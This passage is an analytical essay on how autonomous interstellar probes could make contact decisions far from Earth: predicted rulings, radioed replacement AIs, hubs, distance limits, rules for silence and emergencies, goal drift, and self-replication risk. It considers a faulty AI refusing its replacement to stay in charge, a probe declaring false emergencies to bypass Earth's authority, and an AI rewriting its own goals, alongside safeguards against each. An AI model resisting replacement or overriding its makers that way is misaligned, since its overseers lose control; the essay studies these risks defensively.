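Predicting Earth's ruling could, in the best case, help a great deal. Suppose again that the probe alone has a 0.6 chance of deciding rightly and Earth has 0.9. On a yes-or-no question, a system that guessed Earth's ruling correctly nine times in ten would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and it would answer at once. Waiting 200 years for the real ruling would then be worthwhile only if the yearly risk of losing the choice were below about 0.05 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for a probe that relied on its own judgement.

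Accuracy doesn't give the prediction authority, though. Even if an opinion poll predicts an election perfectly, the winner takes office because people voted. They could have voted differently, and the result binds the losers because they had a chance to persuade other voters.

A closer comparison is an unconscious patient. In many countries a relative may decide about treatment by asking what the patient would have wanted. Doctors accept this because the patient can't answer in time and the law recognises the relative's role. A prediction of Earth's answer could have authority on the same terms, but people on Earth would have to authorise the system beforehand, use it only when a real answer couldn't arrive in time, and keep the power to overrule it later. The system would then be exercising delegated judgement, with a clear instruction about what to aim for.

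One weakness of the comparison is that a patient usually had settled wishes before the accident, while people on Earth may have no view about a particular alien planet until they have argued about it. The system would then have to predict the outcome of a debate that has not happened.

The makers can at least check how accurately the probe predicts Earth's rulings. When a choice can wait, the probe can send its prediction with the question and later compare it with the ruling. A probe at Proxima could do this about five times in a century if Earth deliberated for ten years each time. At 1,000 light-years the first comparison would take two thousand years, so a probe could build up a record only at short distances, where its predictions are least needed.

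### Sending a newer AI by radio

Earth could send the probe a new decision-maker at the speed of light. Hein and Baxter describe a "traveling AI" that moves between stars as data, and note that engineers already update spacecraft software in flight. An Ambassador could also send home the full record of a meeting with aliens, which Earth could use to train and transmit a better AI.

An AI transmitted from Earth to a probe d light-years away is d years old when it arrives. At 100 light-years, its values would be a century old, as would those behind a ruling sent from Earth. But the ruling would also be based on old facts, whereas the AI could observe the planet for itself.

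Earth could also send new AIs to a probe without waiting for a question. If it sent one every ten years, a probe 100 light-years away would always have an AI that had left Earth no more than 110 years earlier.

The probe would need about three months to receive a one-terabyte AI at a million bits per second, and about 250 years at a thousand. The probe's computer would also have to be able to run the AI, so people on Earth would need to keep a working copy of the old hardware or send plans from which the probe could build a newer computer.

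The most serious failure is a takeover by a forged replacement AI, which would control everything the probe does from then on, whereas a forged order makes it do one wrong thing. If the old AI is allowed to reject its replacement, a faulty old AI could keep itself in charge, but if it has to accept whatever arrives, it can't resist a forgery. A simple, separate circuit that only checked the signature would be safer than leaving the decision to either AI.

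### Asking a nearer centre

Suppose a probe is 1,000 light-years from Earth but only 10 from a hub, a permanent station that can make contact decisions. With ten years of deliberation in either place, an answer takes 30 years from the hub and 2,010 from Earth. If the members of a society live about as long as we do, the hub could answer within a lifetime.

In Watson's design, each probe reports to the probe that built it, typically about five light-years away. This parent could also rule on contact decisions, though Watson doesn't propose it, and an answer would take about ten years plus the time the parent needed to decide. The parent could help catch errors caused by radiation damage, since radiation is unlikely to have harmed both machines in the same way, but it has the same software and would tend to make the same mistakes in judgement.

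A hub with people on it would have better judgement, but its authority would be uncertain. If Earth granted it a charter, the hub would be applying instructions about a thousand years old, so it would still be exercising delegated judgement, though with more minds and better equipment. The people at the hub could also claim authority of their own, because a hostile civilization ten light-years away would threaten them first. That is a good reason for them to have a say, but only on their own behalf.

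Several hubs could also disagree, as the rival popes did, and a probe might consult whichever one usually approved requests. To prevent this, the hubs' makers would have to assign each star to a single hub in advance. Setting up a hub would also take a long time, since builders traveling at a tenth of light speed would need about 10,000 years to get there from Earth.

### Staying within reach of Earth

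People could also avoid the problem by keeping every probe close enough to consult them. If they accept a total wait of at most T years, including D years to decide, a probe can be at most (T − D)/2 light-years away. The star counts here are rough, based on the density of stars near the Sun.

| Longest acceptable wait (D = 10) | Farthest probe | Stars within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20 light-years | About 100 |
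| 200 years | 95 light-years | About 10,000 |
| 2,000 years | 995 light-years | About 10 million |

A limit of 95 light-years would still leave ten thousand stars to explore, enough to keep people busy for a very long time. It would also rule out all but one in ten million of the galaxy's stars.

Limiting speed instead delays exploration. Suppose self-replicating probes move outward in steps of five light-years, and each generation must ask Earth for permission before it launches the next. At the nth step the round trip takes 10n years, so the waits add up to about r²/5 years by the time the probes are r light-years out. The probes would wait about 1,900 years in total to reach 100 light-years and 200,000 to reach 1,000. Reaching the edge of a region 50,000 light-years in radius would require 500 million years of waiting, whereas Freitas thought self-replicating probes could explore the whole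 galaxy in 1 to 10 million. Earth could shorten the waits by approving several steps at once, but it would then be approving steps into systems that no probe had visited.

A limit on distance also has to be enforced, for example by letting each line of probes copy itself only a fixed number of times. Nineteen generations at five light-years each would keep the probes within 95 light-years. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, models this method on human cells, which lose part of the protective cap on their chromosomes at each division and stop dividing after about 50. Cancer cells escape this limit by rebuilding the caps, and Ellery finds that counters in machines are vulnerable to the same kind of runaway copying.

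No counter binds people who never agreed to it, so a single government or company could break the limit with one launch.

### A rule for mixed cases

Most missions would combine several of these methods, so the probe needs to know which to use. A simple rule has three steps:

1. Always report, before acting if possible and again afterwards.
2. If the choice will probably outlast the answer, wait.
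3. Otherwise, take the mildest reversible step.

Reporting comes first because, even if Earth's answer arrives too late for the current case, Earth can correct the instructions for later ones and nearby probes get a warning within a few years. What counts as "probably" depends on the yearly risk of losing the choice, the length of the wait, and how bad a mistake would be.

The table applies the rule at three distances, with ten years of deliberation.

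| The probe's question | 4.2 light-years (18 years) | 100 light-years (210 years) | 10,000 light-years (20,010 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it land among microbes? | Wait | Wait | Wait, if it can make its own parts |
| May it contact a society with walled towns? | Wait | Wait | Keep away |
| May it answer a direct call? | Stay silent | Send an echo and nothing more | Send an echo and nothing more |
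| May it deflect an asteroid due in 100 years? | Wait | Decide without Earth | Decide without Earth |

Under the rule, a probe that finds microbes should wait for an answer at any distance, since a mass extinction during a 20,000-year wait is very unlikely. Keeping the probe working that long is difficult. If each part lasts 50 years on average, the probe would need nearly 500 spares of each to be reasonably sure of lasting, so it would have to mine materials and make the parts itself. If it can't, it should report and leave the decision to a later visitor.

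A society with walled towns could well stay unaware of the probe for 210 years. It probably wouldn't for 20,010 years, because people on Earth went from the first walled towns to the telescope in less than half that time. The mildest step is to keep away, which the probe can do for as long as it lasts. In practice, this means the makers decided against contact before launch.

A direct call is harder, because a probe can't take back a reply, but if it stays silent it can still reply later. If the callers live about as long as we do, most of them would still be alive when Earth's ruling reached a probe at Proxima, but all of them would be dead by the time a ruling reached one 100 light-years away. At that distance, repeating their signal back seems a reasonable compromise. It tells them that something heard them, as Bracewell imagined, and reveals nothing about Earth.

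The rule stops helping in the asteroid case because the impact would come before Earth's answer. A century before impact, changing the asteroid's speed by about 2 millimetres a second would be enough to shift it by the radius of a planet like Earth. Such a push looks mild, and the probe could cancel it with another one. But by the time Earth's answer arrives, the probe will have made the decision, whether or not it pushes the asteroid.

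If an asteroid is heading for a city, most people would want the probe to deflect it. The case is less clear if the planet has only animals. If a visitor had deflected the asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago, it would have saved the dinosaurs, and humans would probably never have existed. Neither deflecting an asteroid nor letting it hit can be undone, so the probe's makers have to tell it in advance which kinds of inhabitants it may rescue.

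### What silence should mean

Earth may never answer, because an autonomous probe could outlive the civilization that built it, as Gertz and Marcy point out. They consider this an advantage, since the probe could still talk to others after its makers were gone. But it also means that a probe that refers decisions to Earth needs a rule for interpreting silence.

The existing rule for radio detections is "silence means hold". The text Garrett and colleagues published forbids any reply while consultations continue. Under "silence means proceed", the probe would announce its plan and proceed unless an objection arrived by a deadline.

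Both a hold rule and a proceed rule give power to whoever can delay Earth's answer. Under a hold rule, a minority that opposes contact only has to keep the debate going, and under a proceed rule, a minority that wants contact can do the same or jam the transmitter. But if a war destroyed Earth's transmitters, a hold rule would leave the inhabitants alone, though they might miss some help, while a proceed rule would have the probe act in the name of people who never heard the question.

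The instructions a probe follows when no answer comes matter more as distance grows. If half of all organisations disappear every 200 years, the chance that any particular one survives the 10,000 years a question takes to arrive is about one in a thousand trillion. Successors might take its place, but a probe that far away should expect no reply, so its makers effectively make the decision when they specify how it should interpret silence.

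It makes sense to use each rule for different actions. If no reply has come from Earth, a probe could go ahead with something it can stop or undo, such as moving to an orbit around the star that gives a better view of the planet. It should hold off on landing, making contact and copying itself. Inhabitants whom contact would have helped would lose out, and no default can avoid every such loss.

### When the probe claims an emergency

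Any rule that lets a probe act when it can't wait for an answer also gives it a way to bypass Earth's authority. Commanders and officials have often justified unauthorised action by saying there was no time to ask, and Alcock's superiors accepted his reasons only after he had won.

Even an honest probe will often be wrong when it declares an emergency. Suppose real emergencies occur at a rate of 0.1 percent a year, and the probe mistakes something harmless for one at a rate of 1 percent a year. Over a 210-year wait, there is about a 19 percent chance of at least one real emergency and an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm. On average, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

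The makers can reduce the risk from false alarms in several ways. They can define an emergency by things the probe can measure, such as an asteroid's calculated path, and exclude guesses about what the inhabitants intend. They can list the few actions an emergency permits. They can require confirmation from a second system with different software and its own instruments. If that system wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, the remaining false alarms would be no more common than real ones.

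The Roman Republic used a similar separation. In a crisis, a consul named a dictator, normally for no more than six months, so the man who got the extra power had not declared the emergency himself. This worked for centuries, until Sulla and Caesar became dictators without the usual limit. A probe's emergency powers should likewise end on a fixed date unless the second system renews them.

### Drift and punishment

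A probe that leaves Earth with good judgement might no longer have it on arrival. Michaud suggests that the AI might connect data in new ways during the voyage, or that radiation might alter it as the probe ran into matter between the stars. Science Frontiers summarises letters from *Physics Today* in 1982 whose writers already thought radiation could change a machine's objectives along with its programs. Hein and Baxter add that a self-improving probe might deliberately rewrite the goals by which it judges improvement.

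Damage is easier to repair, since the probe can restore its software from stored copies. In "Long Shot", a Vernor Vinge story that Hein and Baxter retell, component failures on a 10,000-year voyage make a ship's AI forget its mission, and only a backup memory saves it.

Learning is harder to guard against, because the probe is supposed to learn. The makers could put the rules on hardware that the AI can't reach, so a reader who replied to Michaud's essay went too far in arguing that a machine can keep its programming forever only if it isn't intelligent enough to understand and alter that programming. But error correction would preserve whatever the AI had taught itself, including bad ideas.

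The probe could keep a locked copy of its AI as it was at launch and require the copy's approval for any irreversible action. The copy would have to date from launch, because a check against last year's version would pass a long series of small changes even if they added up to a large one. But the copy would have less information about the planet, so it might veto sensible actions.

Earth can't supervise the probe's decisions as they happen. Michaud notes that new instructions take years to reach the probe, and that Earth must wait more years to learn whether the probe obeyed them. Nobody could punish a disobedient probe in time, and punishment wouldn't work on most machines anyway, so the makers have to rely on design, tests and a second system on site. Earth can still have some influence over later events by stopping updates, warning other probes to ignore the faulty one, and refusing to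 launch more of the same design.

### The case against self-replication

A self-replicating probe passes its faults on to its copies. According to Michaud, who opposes such probes, William Newman and Carl Sagan argued that nobody would ever build them, because they would threaten their builders and every other intelligent species they met.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, gives the fullest reply to Sagan and Newman's fear that a copying error would produce probes that multiplied like a cancer and consumed the galaxy's matter. The physicist Frank Tipler had already answered that engineers could build in a check, such as a checksum, so that a faulty copy would never start working. Wiley adds that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copyings, one per star, while a human body goes through about 10,000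 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. Many people never get cancer, so he puts the risk for a whole galaxy of probes at about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

This assumes that building a spacecraft from asteroid rock is at least as reliable as cell division, which has been refined by evolution for billions of years. The immune system can also destroy abnormal cells, whereas a faulty probe may be five light-years from the nearest machine that could detect the fault. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) notes that faulty probes might destroy themselves as damaged cells do, but that this sometimes fails in cells, which can cause cancer.

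Wiley also argues that if nobody can imagine wise humans turning into a cancer as they explore the galaxy, people shouldn't fear that equally intelligent machines would. This argument may answer the worry that probes would consume the galaxy, but it offers little reassurance about contact decisions, since intelligent humans on voyages of exploration have made many bad ones.

Hardware can degrade even if the software is perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers machines that each build a slightly worse copy of themselves. In his illustration, each generation loses 5 percent of its function, and replication slows until it stops after 45 generations, at 225 light-years. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. Kowald calls this a toy model, and the 5 percent is his own assumption.

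He also argues that designers would have no reason to prevent the decline. They would want quick results from nearby stars, and precision would slow the copying. If he is right, all the probes would stay within a 450-year round trip of Earth, so Earth could still answer them. But the outermost probes, which would wait longest for a reply, would also be in the worst condition.

A bad rule in the standing instructions may be a greater danger than copying errors, because even perfect copying would pass it on to every probe. If one star system in a thousand has life, and the instructions lead probes to mistake a living world for a sterile one 1 percent of the time, a single probe that visits one random system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making that mistake. Probes that visit all 100 billion stars in the galaxy would make it about a million times. Earth could send a correction, but it would have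 to catch up with the leading probes, and many of the misjudged worlds would already have been mined.

A reader of Michaud's essay objected that a human colony is also a self-reproducing machine, since it can found other colonies, and those could become aggressive. This is a fair criticism of anyone who fears self-reproducing machines but welcomes human settlers. It is also a reason to make colonists follow the same contact rules as probes.

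Ellery thinks self-replicating machines are too useful for people to give up, so the risk needs direct control. Of his earlier safeguards, he considers only error correction suitable for an interstellar probe. The others work by cutting off supplies, which is impossible when a probe mines its own. A stricter control for contact decisions would let probes copy themselves only in systems that show no sign of life and require them to refer every other case to Earth. If life is rare, this would leave most of the galaxy open to them.
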